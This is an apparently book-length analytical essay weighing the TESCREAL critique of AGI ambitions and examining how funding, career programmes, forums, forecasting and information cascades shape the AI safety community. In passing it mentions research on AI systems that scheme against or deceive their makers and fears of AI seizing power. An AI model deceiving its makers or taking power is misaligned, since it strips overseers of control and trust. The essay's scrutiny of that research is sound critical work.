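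Gebru and Torres support the claim about prejudice by quoting prominent members and pointing to support for Charles Murray, a writer known for his claims about race and intelligence, and to a widespread preoccupation with IQ. Torres's best-known example, in *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*, is an email that Bostrom sent to the extropians as a student in 1996, in which he asserted that black people were less intelligent than white people. He apologised for it in 2023.

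An email by someone so influential matters more than one by an obscure member. But a set of damning quotations can't show that a prejudice is common in a movement, or more common there than among bankers or physicists. To establish either, researchers would need to survey members and, for the second, a comparison group.

*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, goes further and blames these attitudes for AI systems that harm marginalised groups. But companies with no interest in AGI have also built biased software by training it on records of past decisions. Such bias can arise without prejudice among AGI's founders, though their prejudice might make them slower to notice or fix it.

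### Would companies have pursued AGI anyway?

Torres has made increasingly strong claims about these ideologies' influence. In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (2023), they called the ideologies "a central reason" why OpenAI and DeepMind were trying to build AGI. In *TESCREAL*, a more recent entry for an Oxford encyclopedia, Torres presents the framework as a way to get at the "root causes" of the race to build AGI, which they say emerged to fulfil a cosmic mission.

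Some of the leaders talk about a mission. "I've been waiting for this my whole life," Sam Altman said of the singularity in July 2026, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). Demis Hassabis, the founder of DeepMind, has said we are in the "foothills" of the singularity. Altman has also invested tens of millions of dollars in longevity research and suggested that we will be the first species to design its own descendants. Given how he describes these beliefs, they probably had some effect on his choice of career.

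Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) cites Altman's remark that Yudkowsky got many people interested in AGI and was "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. Altman made the remark while claiming that Yudkowsky, who was by then begging laboratories to stop, had done more than anyone to speed up AGI. The remark was partly a joke at a critic's expense, so it is weaker evidence of Yudkowsky's influence than it looks, though other people's accounts of the period also give him a role.

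The goal of AGI is older than the bundle of ideologies. IEEE's *Artificial general intelligence* traces it to the proposals that founded the field in the 1950s. By the late 1990s most researchers were working on narrower tasks, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that people adopted the term "AGI" to get back to the original aim. Her account is compatible with that of Gebru and Torres, since some of those people were transhumanists. Their high hopes for AGI may explain why they cared about the goal when their colleagues had given it up.

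The thesis is therefore most convincing for the years from about 2000 to 2015, when AGI was unfashionable and a few believers with rich friends could make a large difference. It is least convincing for the years after ChatGPT, when even a company unfamiliar with cosmism would have had ample reason to compete. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* notes that OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people "at most economically valuable work", a prospect that would attract investors with no interest in immortality. If competition now sustains the race, changing transhumanists' minds might not slow it much.

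### What longtermism adds

Longtermists argue that future people matter as much as we do, that there could be vastly more of them, and that we can affect whether they live and how well. On this view, human extinction would be terrible mainly because all those people would never exist. Torres objects that someone could use this reasoning to justify neglecting or harming people now for the sake of a distant paradise.

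How much the longtermist argument matters depends on the size of the risk. About 8 billion people are alive today. Suppose, for illustration, that another 800 billion will live if humanity survives. A 1% risk of extinction then amounts to an expected loss of 80 million living people and 8 billion future ones. The 80 million are reason enough to worry, so someone who believes in a 1% risk doesn't need longtermism. If the risk is one in a billion, the expected loss is eight living people and 800 future ones, and only the future people could make the risk a priority.

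Ozy Brennan, a rationalist writer, argues in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that almost nobody in these movements worries about AI because of such tiny probabilities. Those who worry think the danger is large and will come soon. Brennan concludes that Torres's real disagreement with longtermists is about facts. That seems right about most people who worry about AI, but a foundation choosing between malaria nets and AI research may still weigh future people heavily. If it thought the risk was small, it would have to do so to justify funding AI research.

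Longtermism is also a poor reason to hurry. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom estimated how many potential lives humanity loses for every second it delays settling the universe. He nevertheless concluded that, on utilitarian assumptions, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years, because the universe will last so long. Anyone who accepts this calculation and still races to build AGI must also believe that others will build it first or that waiting is itself dangerous, and neither belief follows from caring about the future.

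### Yudkowsky and Andreessen

Accelerationists and people who want to halt AI share much of this ancestry but draw opposite conclusions from it. Torres includes accelerationists in the bundle, although the acronym has no letter for them, and compares the two groups' disagreement to a family dispute. Truthdig reported that Marc Andreessen described himself on Twitter as a "TESCREAList" for a while.

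Brennan grants that the two sides share assumptions an outsider might miss. Both think that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that intelligent beings descended from us should spread to the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose agreement about voting would strike a medieval peasant. But Brennan later told Religion News Service that the similarity between the two sides has limits, because Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, while many people in AI safety expect it either to kill everyone or to make everyone immortal.

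Yudkowsky's career is harder to explain with this thesis. In 2000 he wrote that the singularity was a good thing and that people should help make it happen. A few years later he was working on its dangers, and he now wants governments to stop it. His estimate of the danger changed, but he apparently still hopes to defeat death, since Brennan calls him one of the most "profoundly anti-death" people they have ever met.

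According to Brennan, Torres gave up transhumanism and now supports a moratorium on AI research. Torres and Yudkowsky therefore want fairly similar policies, but in order to bring about nearly opposite futures. A person's position on transhumanism may indicate that she has thought about AGI, but it doesn't reliably predict whether she wants anyone to build it.

### Hinton, Bengio and Beijing

Geoffrey Hinton took up neural networks in the 1970s because he wanted to understand the brain. In 2023 he said he had expected machines to become smarter than people in 30 to 50 years or more, and that recent systems had changed his mind. Yoshua Bengio has described a similar change after ChatGPT appeared. Neither came to AI through transhumanism. Both had been exposed to arguments from people who did, and those arguments may have influenced how they worry. But their alarm also depended on decades of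 their own research and on programs they could test.

Gebru and Torres could fairly say that they set out to explain the pursuit of AGI, not Hinton and Bengio's alarm. But Hinton and Bengio also helped invent the methods that the laboratories use, so a history that attributes the whole enterprise to inherited ideology has to account for scientists who were curious about brains. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, made a broader version of this complaint when he told Religion News Service in 2026 that the thesis was "highly polemical" and ignored many other strands in the history of AI. Torres answered that polemic was in the eye of the beholder and that more and more people were using the framework, but neither point addresses the omissions Lazar described.

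China offers a less familiar comparison. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said that he pursues AGI mainly out of curiosity. The computer scientist Song-Chun Zhu left Los Angeles in 2020 to set up an institute for general AI in Beijing, and describes his goal in words adapted from a Confucian philosopher. Chinese scientists can also share the fear of extinction from AI. Ya-Qin Zhang, a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing, signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on that risk.

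These men seem to want AGI without belonging to the bundle, so its values can't be necessary for wanting AGI. They may still have got the goal from people who did belong. Zhu had spent nearly three decades in America, and Liang started DeepSeek after ChatGPT had shown what was possible. People can adopt a goal without the philosophy that first made it attractive, much as they can do yoga without becoming Hindus. The American ideologies would then help explain how the race to build AGI began, but not why Beijing is in it.

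### A bundle too loose to be wrong?

If people who want to build AGI, people who want to ban it and people who expect it to be something like the internet all count as members, it is hard to imagine what would refute the thesis. The seven beliefs also overlap. Brennan calls cosmism a near-synonym for extropianism, and says that Torres writes as though anyone who holds one of the beliefs holds them all. Gebru and Torres are more careful in the paper itself, where they acknowledge that not everyone trying to build AGI subscribes to these views and that some may not realise how close they are to them.

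That caution is accurate, but it makes the thesis harder to test. Researchers could make it more testable by deciding in advance who counts as a member and reading what the founders of AI companies wrote before they founded them. They could then compare founders who set out to build AGI with equally rich and capable founders who chose translation software or self-driving cars. If transhumanist ideas were just as common in the second group, those ideas would not explain the choice. Nobody seems to have done this, and Gebru and Torres chose their examples from people already connected to AGI.

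### Whose future is it?

Many of these objections would matter less if Gebru and Torres made no claim about causes. Their best argument is about whose values guide AGI, and it holds even if every forecast of the technology is correct. Altman may well be right that people can design their own descendants, but most people have never said they want designed descendants. Inferring from Huxley's eugenics that AGI is impossible or harmless would be the genetic fallacy, and the argument about values doesn't depend on that inference.

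The argument also doesn't depend on the history of eugenics, because a critic can quote what the heads of the laboratories say today and ask who authorised them. Another of the paper's arguments can be judged without that history too. Gebru and Torres say that nobody can design proper safety tests for a system meant to do everything, since engineers test a product against its intended use.

Some of the disagreement about values is about what counts as "extinction". Torres told Religion News Service that even the best outcome of the race would leave our species "sidelined, marginalized, disempowered and eliminated". Brennan replied that Torres is free to believe an uploaded copy with Brennan's memories and personality would not be Brennan, but objected to the contempt with which Torres treats people who think otherwise. If everyone alive eventually chose to become such a copy, a transhumanist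 might say that humanity had survived and was doing well, while Torres would say that it had died out, even though they agreed about everything that had happened.

The same problem affects the definition of existential risk. If humanity's prospects include settling the galaxy, a future in which people chose never to build AGI and lived contentedly on Earth until the sun made it uninhabitable might count as an existential catastrophe, although many people would call it a success.

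## How careers, funding and forums sustain the AI safety community

The extropians' ideas about AI would have faded with their mailing list if nobody new had taken them up. In 2000, a student who worried about intelligent machines could do little more than post about it. A student today can get career advice, a training fellowship and a grant, and can post on a forum whose many readers take the subject seriously. These institutions might keep people worried even if the evidence turned against their beliefs, or they might help the community find out that it is wrong.

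### Epistemic cultures and epistemic communities

The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina uses "epistemic culture" for the practices by which a group produces and certifies what it counts as knowledge. In *Epistemic Cultures* (1999), she compared molecular biologists with particle physicists. When a procedure failed, the biologists usually varied it until something worked, often without finding out what had gone wrong. The physicists could not easily rerun a huge experiment, so they spent much of their time studying the errors of their own detectors. Both groups were doing good science. Kruse and Silvast's *Alignment Work and Epistemic Cultures* adds the idea of "alignment work", unrelated to AI alignment, to explain how people trained so differently manage to collaborate.

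The political scientist Peter Haas defined an epistemic community in 1992 as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a subject and "an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge" about it, who share values, beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and a policy they want governments to adopt. One example is the scientists who pressed for a treaty to protect the ozone layer. Particle physicists share an epistemic culture but seldom have a common policy to promote. Chemists and lawyers can belong to the same epistemic community even though their cultures are quite different. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) applied Haas's idea to AI researchers in general and predicted that they would remain persuasive, partly because they have access to executives and politicians.

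### Ahmed and colleagues' four sites

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton used both ideas in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (*First Monday*, 2024) to study what practices had built the AI safety community and kept it together. According to a summary from CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy, they argue that people drawn to effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one epistemic community, whose recruitment and research reinforce each other.

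Ahmed and her colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student. The student joins a group that reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models, and reads about safety on the community's forums in her spare time. Eventually she realises that the people who shaped her career also shape what companies and governments think about AI. She has learned her moral convictions and her factual beliefs from the same people, and the researchers think outsiders need to understand how the two combine before they can evaluate the community's claims.

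They qualitatively analysed four "sites": web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They set AI ethics and other neighbouring communities aside to describe this one closely, so they can't show that its practices are unusual. They define an epistemic community by its shared values and methods of producing knowledge, without Haas's condition that its members have recognised expertise. This is sensible for a field whose expertise is disputed, but the definition is broad enough to include groups with no recognised expertise, such as astrologers.

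Ahmed and her colleagues emphasise how the sites hold the community together and spread its ideas. Each site could also change people's minds, and whether to trust the community depends on how often that happens.

### A student, her mentor and a forum

Career advisers such as 80,000 Hours tell people who want to do good that reducing the risks of AI is among the best things they can do. A student who finds this convincing applies for a fellowship, while her unconvinced friend becomes a doctor and stops reading the forum. Nobody pressured either of them, but after a few years of such choices, the people in the field will agree with one another far more than the people who first heard the argument did.

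The training programmes have plenty of applicants. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that MATS, which pairs beginners with experienced researchers for about six months, received roughly 20 times as many applications as it had three years earlier and had become nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. With that much choice, mentors can pick students who already find their mentor's research problem important. Mentors can also correct beginners, who may well arrive with a cruder and more frightening version of the argument about AI risk than the one their mentors believe.

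A post on LessWrong can attract detailed objections within days, while even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper. Some objections on the community's forums concern its basic beliefs. Briggs's comparison of AI warnings with failed messiahs appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, and LessWrong readers learned on the site that Yudkowsky had relied on a discredited story about flying saucers.

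But readers also vote on posts, and unpopular ones become less visible. The AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, admits writers only after they have earned "significant trust" from existing members, and its moderators say that working on alignment for a living isn't enough. A professor who thinks the whole field is mistaken would therefore need the approval of people she disagrees with to post there. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, reported in 2023 on why safety researchers outside universities don't publish in the usual places. One of their reasons was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." He published this criticism on LessWrong, which is some evidence that such criticism is tolerated there.

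### Forecasts that nobody can score yet

Forecasts of AI catastrophe can reinforce one another before anyone can check them. Suppose a newcomer to a forum puts the chance of catastrophe at 2%, sees that the regulars she admires say 20%, and raises her estimate to 10%. The forum's next survey counts her as one more worried person, and the next newcomer reads that survey. Forecasting ought to be the easiest of the community's activities to correct, because someone who gives a date and a probability can be publicly proved wrong. Her record on questions about this year's elections can show that she is careful, but nobody can score her forecast for 2060 until that year.

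The choice of forecasters also matters. *Big Picture AI Safety* cites a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, where 154 people gave a median date of 2031 for human-level AI, and a survey of 1,714 AI researchers, whose median was 2047, though the two defined human-level AI differently. Either group could be right, but someone who sees only the Metaculus forecast will think the matter more settled than it is.

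The forecasts may also have less influence than Ahmed and her colleagues suggest. *Bottlenecks to more impactful crowd forecasting* is by a supporter of the method who nevertheless didn't know of many cases in which a crowd's forecast had affected an important decision. If decision-makers ignore the forecasts, the forecasts can neither correct nor mislead them.

### Prizes for proving the funder wrong

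In 2022 the Future Fund, the grant-maker attached to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes of between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that informed its assumptions about AI. After FTX went bankrupt, Beckstead updated *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* to say that the winners were very unlikely to get their money, and suggested that entrants try a similar contest run by Open Philanthropy, the foundation that has given the most to the field.

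That contest drew 135 entries, and six winners shared $225,000, according to Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. One winning essay argued that AI systems are less than 1% likely to deceive their makers by default, and another that financial markets were not pricing in transformative AI within 30 years. The foundation separately paid $75,000 to the organisers of a forecasting tournament whose results it considered the best recent challenge to its view of AI. A church would be unlikely to reward challenges to its beliefs in this way.

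A prize can still strengthen a belief. Someone who thinks the question silly won't spend a month on an entry, and entrants have to argue in terms that the funder's judges find interesting. The judges did not endorse every argument in the winning essays, and the foundation went on making large grants to reduce the risk. It may have weighed the criticisms properly and found them unconvincing. Outsiders could check this if funders published their probabilities before and after each contest, along with any grants they changed as a result.

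### How a grant can select a belief

The prizes were small compared with the grants. In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a very large sum for the field at the time. Open Philanthropy began a programme on AI risk soon afterwards and had granted $330 million by 2023, as Campos and Schiff report from the foundation's own records in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*. Between January 2024 and late 2025, when it changed its name to Coefficient Giving, it gave more than $205 million to groups concerned with the arrival of very powerful AI, according to Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. These sums are large for a small research field but not for the industry it studies. At the rate planned for 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together would spend $330 million in about four hours.

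The size of the field depends on whom you count. In conference papers from 2020 to 2025, Roytburg and Miller found 9,634 authors who had written only about safety, but 1,233 of them had written more than one such paper. Their definition of safety was broad, so many of the others may be students who helped with one paper on making programs more reliable. Neither figure includes people who work on policy or publish only on forums.

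One big funder can make a belief common among leading researchers without changing anyone's mind. For example, 100 researchers might apply to a foundation for 30 grants. Half think the main danger is an AI that suddenly seizes power, and half think it is people gradually handing power over to machines. The foundation finds the sudden version more plausible, so it funds 24 of the first group and six of the second. Five years later it asks leading researchers, most of them its own grantees, what they fear, and 80% say a sudden seizure of power. The foundation takes this as confirmation, although the result reflects whom it funded rather than any new evidence.

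Campos and Schiff write that it is hard to overstate how far Open Philanthropy's money allowed it to express its own strategic preferences. Until about 2015, the field's leading institution was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose members thought controlling AGI would be extremely difficult and the decisive advances might come very suddenly. The people who gained influence after that, with Open Philanthropy's support, were more hopeful on both points. If the foundation selected for beliefs, it seems to have favored less fearful ones than the founders held.

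Funders and companies also influence which methods become popular. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a model step by step, "misguided", and blamed its popularity on Anthropic's leaders and sympathetic grant-makers. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, two academics who work on the subject, described the incentives more lightheartedly: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." These comments are decent evidence that money affects what people study, but weaker evidence that it affects whether they expect a catastrophe, since a person can take a grant to study the inside of a model without expecting one.

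### Few papers on catastrophe

Outsiders can repeat the experiment in a research paper, which they can't do with a forum post, but they seldom seem to. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) checked ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations properly. This was a pilot study with one coder, and given its margin of error, as many as 28% of such papers could have independent support.

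In a much larger study, *Whose Safety?*, Silva and a co-author (2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. The number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, when it exceeded the number of ethics papers for the first time. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 72% were about interpretability, attempts to make models misbehave, or training them to behave. Only 28, or 1.3%, were mainly about the dangers that the community talks about most in public, such as AI systems that scheme against their makers or help someone build a biological weapon.

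The 1.3% probably understates the attention to catastrophe. Silva gave each paper a single main topic, so a paper that looked inside a model for signs of deception could have counted as interpretability. Adding the papers on supervising AI systems as they become more capable, and those on the theory of intelligent agents, raises the share to about 8%. Research is also often narrower than the goal behind it, and a scientist who wants to cure cancer may study one protein for her whole career.

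Still, a cancer researcher can point to other papers showing that cancer kills people, while the claim that AI may kill everyone rests on arguments that mostly appeared outside these conferences' peer review, in books, on forums and on company websites. A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence defends reasoning outside the usual channels on the grounds that science, like a court that refuses to hear rumours, is reliable but slow. Its example is Svante Arrhenius, who estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide would warm the earth, long before most scientists were worried. Arrhenius is a good example, but to judge this kind of reasoning one would also need to count the people who were as confident as he was and turned out to be wrong.

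Silva found that about 94% of safety papers used automated measurements of models, and about 1% studied people. Only 11% mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers, though mentioning a catastrophe for everyone did not count. None of the 2,182 safety papers named Black communities. Silva concludes that the field has a narrow idea of whose harm counts as a catastrophe, and traces this to the eugenic ancestry that Gebru and Torres describe. The counts can't establish that ancestry, but they do show a practical problem. Several ethics papers found that toxic-language filters meant to make AI safer treat speakers of African American English unfairly. Some of this work appeared at the three ethics conferences, but only 63 of the safety papers did.

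Roytburg and Miller's co-authorship data show the same gap between safety and ethics specialists. Safety specialists wrote with other safety specialists 73.5% of the time, and ethics specialists wrote with other ethics specialists 68.2% of the time. The links between the two camps also depend on a small share of authors. Removing the 400 best-connected of the 4,564 authors raises the share of links within a camp from 83% to 91%.

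The researchers found that chance couldn't explain the separation, but separation between research fields is normal. Heart surgeons, for example, mostly write papers with other heart surgeons. To show that this separation is unusual, the researchers would have to measure it in the same way between two other neighbouring subjects, perhaps machine translation and speech recognition.

One of Silva's results counts against the idea that the AI safety community is closed. Of the safety papers in the study, 97% appeared at the main conferences on machine learning and language, where most reviewers come from outside that community. The study covered only conference papers, so it excluded work that people never submitted. Mainstream review also has blind spots. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Hendrix (2024) quotes the editors of the *First Monday* issue, who argue that the wealth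 and ideology of a few industrialists limit what authors can say in computer science publications. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that it was much easier at the company to publish claims about how good AI would be than claims about its drawbacks.

### Seventeen experts and some newcomers

The 17 experts whom Euan McLean interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* between March 2023 and February 2024 disagreed about the main risks of AI and what form human-level AI would take. Seven accepted, at least to some degree, the idea that an AI with the wrong goals could take over, and two explicitly rejected it. Others were more worried about extreme inequality or the collapse of institutions. Seven expected the first human-level AI to resemble the language models of the time, while four expected something quite different.

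McLean also asked what mistakes the community had made, and the answers were much the same as the complaints outsiders make. There was no consensus, but common answers included relying too much on theory, being too insular, thinking too little for themselves and helping the leading AI companies to race. Some respondents thought calling for a pause was a mistake.

McLean chose participants partly for their variety of opinion, which would exaggerate the disagreement. He also chose people who already thought AI might be an existential risk, and he could not recruit anyone from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, so his sample lacks both ends of the range of opinion. Members of a group can disagree strongly about how AI will cause a disaster while sharing an unexamined assumption that it will.

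The community's factions also have their own institutions. *aog's Shortform*, a LessWrong member's notes, describes one cluster of organisations around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and PauseAI, which wants to stop AI development, and another around Anthropic and the research group Redwood, which works on practical safety techniques. Campos and Schiff report a long dispute over Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI, which some thought had sped up a dangerous race. Others answered that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere and that the grant gave Open Philanthropy some influence over OpenAI's approach to safety. A member who loses faith in one cluster can find friends and employers in the other, which makes it easier for her to change her mind about strategy.

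AI safety has also attracted newcomers. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) described it as a young field without a conference of its own. Saphra, who works at Harvard, told Transformer that academics used to be as suspicious of it as they would be of someone "trying to recruit you to their religion", but that it is now a "super, super hot topic". Britain and the United States have set up government institutes that test AI models.

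Outsiders improve a field's judgement only if they assess its work independently. A computer science professor who built her reputation elsewhere is freer to say that an alignment paper is bad than a new student who comes because the subject is fashionable and the grants are good. The US AI Safety Institute appointed Paul Christiano as its head of safety. He had led safety research at OpenAI and then founded a non-profit in the same field. He was an obvious choice because few people knew more about the subject, but his appointment spread the community's expertise without adding an independent check on it.

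### Phages and telepathy

Defenders of the community can say that every young science has its own funders, jargon and meeting places. Molecular biology got its name in 1938 from Warren Weaver, an official at the Rockefeller Foundation, which paid for much of the early work. In the 1940s the physicist Max Delbrück gathered a small group to study phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. The group agreed to concentrate on a few strains, circulated an informal newsletter and ran a summer course to recruit newcomers. It might have seemed insular to a sociologist, but it helped to found modern genetics.

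Parapsychology also had private donors, a journal, a professional association and plenty of technical terms. From the 1930s, J. B. Rhine ran a laboratory at Duke University that tested people for telepathy with specially designed cards. After decades of work, the field had still found no effect that sceptics could reliably reproduce.

An observer who looked only at the funding and newsletters could not have told which of these sciences would succeed. The phage group differed in that other laboratories could repeat its experiments and get the same results. Some AI safety work can also be checked this way, since anyone with access to a model can test whether a given trick makes it misbehave. Nobody can yet test in this way whether a future AI would seize power, so the community's success with the first kind of question is only limited evidence that it is right about the second.

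### Specialised or closed?

A community can have its own ways of finding things out without being closed. It is closed if it would keep the same beliefs whatever it found, and this should show in how it responds to criticism. The AI safety community has responded fairly well to criticism of its methods and projects. Google DeepMind cut back some of its work on mechanistic interpretability after critics inside and outside the community attacked the approach. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, shut down one of its main programmes because of serious doubts about whether it was doing good or harm. But an organisation can give up a technique or a programme while remaining certain of the danger it was meant to reduce.

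A better test would compare how the community treats alarming and reassuring results. Researchers quoted in Transformer compare studies of scheming AI to 1970s research on teaching apes language, in which enthusiastic scientists read too much into the animals' behavior. They worry that a small, overlapping group of authors who all expect AGI soon may be making the same mistake with their models. One could test this by sending forum readers two versions of the same experiment, one in which the model schemes and one in which it doesn't, and asking them to rate the method.

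In 1977 the psychologist Michael Mahoney ran a similar test on 75 reviewers for a psychology journal, and they rated the same method more highly when the results agreed with their own views. The AI safety community would therefore have to show more bias than those reviewers to count as unusually closed. A fair comparison would also test people who think talk of catastrophe is nonsense.

People who leave the field because they have changed their minds are harder to detect. A researcher who decides that AI is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe has lost her main reason for trying to prevent one. She may leave on good terms for a job at a malaria charity, and later interviews with AI safety experts won't include her. The field could therefore look nearly unanimous about the danger even if it were fully open to dissent. Programmes such as MATS could measure this effect by asking each year's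 entrants how likely they think a catastrophe is, and asking them again five years later, whether or not they still work in the field.

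## Conformity, status and close-knit living

Grants and career programmes can fill a field with people who agree, but Joan, the engineer who expects AGI within five years, also lives with people who agree with her. Suppose she has four flatmates, all working in AI. They may have copied one another, each trusting the others' judgement despite some private doubts. They may have found that the opinion earns them respect and invitations, while scepticism earns them pity. Or they may have agreed before they met, and moved in together partly for that reason.

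How strongly flatmates' agreement about AI supports their view depends on why they agree. An opinion copied from a flatmate adds little evidence to the original, and people who want approval may not believe what they say. If the flatmates already agreed when they met, each may have reached that view independently, but their agreement doesn't show how common the view is among people who considered the question, because those who reached a different conclusion live elsewhere.

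### Copying, approval and selection

A researcher could begin by questioning the flatmates anonymously. Anyone who had only been seeking approval could then safely admit to doubts. Those who had copied their flatmates' opinions would give the same answer as before, because they believe it, but might struggle to justify it without mentioning other people. To detect selection, the researcher would need to know what the flatmates thought before they moved in. These tests are imperfect because someone rewarded for an opinion for years may come to hold it sincerely.

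Researchers rarely have the earlier answers, and without them influence is very hard to separate from selection. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) gives the example of two students, Pat and Lee, who become friends because both have recently been injured. Their injuries also cause both to gain weight, and an observer might conclude that one friend's weight gain caused the other's. Friends also share surroundings. If all of Joan's flatmates became more worried about AI in the same week, they might have persuaded one another, or they might all have tried the same new model.

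Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, showed that observational data can't reveal whether people influence their friends or choose friends like themselves without strong assumptions. They also showed that imitation can make a lasting trait look like the cause of a choice. Suppose mathematicians fear AI more than poets do. Mathematical training might make the argument for AI risk easier to follow, but copying alone could produce the same difference if mathematicians mostly talk to other mathematicians and a few early ones happened to be worried.

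Random assignment avoids this difficulty. The economist Bruce Sacerdote studied first-year roommates at Dartmouth College, which paired them largely at random. He reported in 2001 that roommates affected each other's grades and whether they joined a fraternity, but not their choice of major. AI researchers aren't assigned housing at random, but a training fellowship could assign desks that way and ask people about AI before and after.

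### How sensible people can copy a mistake

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes how intelligent people who want only to be right can end up agreeing on something false. In an information cascade, people follow earlier choices regardless of their own information.

Imagine people join a research group one at a time, and each announces whether AI is a serious danger. Each starts by thinking the two answers equally likely, then forms a private impression, perhaps from an afternoon with a new model, that is right 70% of the time. They hear all the earlier announcements but don't learn the impressions behind them. Suppose AI really is a serious danger.

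Ruth goes first and announces her impression, since she has nothing else to go on, so Sam can tell what it was. If his own impression matches hers, he repeats her answer. If it differs, he tosses a coin, because the two impressions are equally reliable and cancel out.

Ruth and Sam both give the right answer if both impressions are right (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), or if Ruth's is right, Sam's is wrong and the coin makes him agree with her (0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.105), for a total probability of 0.595. Both give the wrong answer with probability 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.195. They disagree with the remaining probability of 0.21.

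Suppose Ruth and Sam both said that AI was dangerous, but Tess, who comes next, has the impression that it's harmless. Ruth and Sam's answers are about 3.05 times as likely if AI is dangerous as if it isn't (0.595 ÷ 0.195), while Tess's impression is only 0.43 times as likely (0.3 ÷ 0.7). Multiplying these gives odds of about 1.31 to 1, or a 57% probability that AI is dangerous, so she says that it is. She would have said so whatever her impression was, so the next person learns nothing from her answer and has to reason exactly as she did, as does everyone after that.

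If Ruth and Sam disagree, their answers cancel out and Tess is in the position Ruth was in. Eventually a pair will agree and start a cascade, and the probability that the cascade is right is 0.595 ÷ (0.595 + 0.195), or about 75%. About a quarter of groups therefore end up wrong, with nearly all their members in agreement.

If eleven people revealed their private impressions and took a majority vote, the majority would be right 92% of the time. In a cascade, the eleventh person and everyone after add no information. An outsider who saw a thousand people agree in a cascade should be only about 75% sure that they were right, which is hardly surer than after hearing one person's private impression.

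The same arithmetic applies to dismissing the risk. The quarter of groups that go wrong are confident sceptics if AI is dangerous and confident worriers if it is harmless. A computer science department could stay unworried for years because the first two professors asked about extinction laughed. A new lecturer who doubted this view might reasonably decide that her colleagues knew something she didn't, although most of them had set aside their own doubts for the same reason.

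### What weakens a cascade

The problem is worse when the first speaker is respected. If everyone knows that Ruth is slightly better informed than the others, Sam will follow her without tossing a coin, and the group will be only as reliable as she is. The judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, avoided this by voting in reverse order of seniority, as Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) note in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*. Newcomers to the rationalist community who start with Yudkowsky's essays read its most senior figure first.

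Publishing reasons helps a great deal, because Tess can then see what Ruth and Sam based their answers on and add her own evidence to theirs. A long enough line of people who do this will settle on the truth. This counts in favour of forums such as LessWrong, where writers are expected to argue for their claims.

Many members of the community also state a probability of catastrophe, which can convey more than a yes or no. Someone with private doubts can say 60% where a firmer believer would say 90%. But adding only one option between yes and no may not help. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate a case in which people can answer only 0, ½ or 1, and lose more the further their answer is from the truth. If each person's private impression is right 70% of the time, everyone chooses ½ as the safe answer, so nobody learns from anyone else's answer.

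Stubborn people also help groups avoid mistakes. If Sam announced his own impression whenever it conflicted with Ruth's, instead of tossing a coin, and everyone in his position did the same, the share of groups that ended up wrong would fall from about 25% to about 16%. Even without such people, a cascade is fragile because it depends on so little information. One published finding, no more reliable than a single person's impression, can be enough to make the next doubter speak up.

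Agreement that people maintain to win approval is more stable than agreement that comes from copying. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that approval-seeking agreement gets stronger as it spreads, because a dissenter has more people to offend. A group that abandons its opinion after modest news is therefore more likely to have been copying than seeking approval. But people who are following the evidence may also change their minds when they get news.

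In laboratory versions of the game, people copy less than the model predicts. In *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues had volunteers guess in turn, in sequences of 20 or 40. Cascades kept forming and collapsing, and only 8 of the 116 longer sequences held a single cascade to the end. In 84% of the breaks, the person responsible had private information against the cascade. When a group switched answers, it usually switched from the wrong one to the right one.

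*Do We Follow Others when We Should?* (Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel, 2012) pooled 13 experiments in which 2,948 people made 30,683 decisions. When a participant's own information was the better guide, participants followed it 92% of the time. When it was better to follow the others instead, they did so only 60% of the time. On this evidence, people lean too far towards their own opinion. But these participants had no careers or friendships at stake, and in most of the experiments they couldn't talk. In another experiment, people followed a predecessor's advice more readily than they copied his action, even though both carried the same information. Advice also left them better off. AI researchers who live and work together give one another a lot of advice.

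### What people in Berkeley kept to themselves
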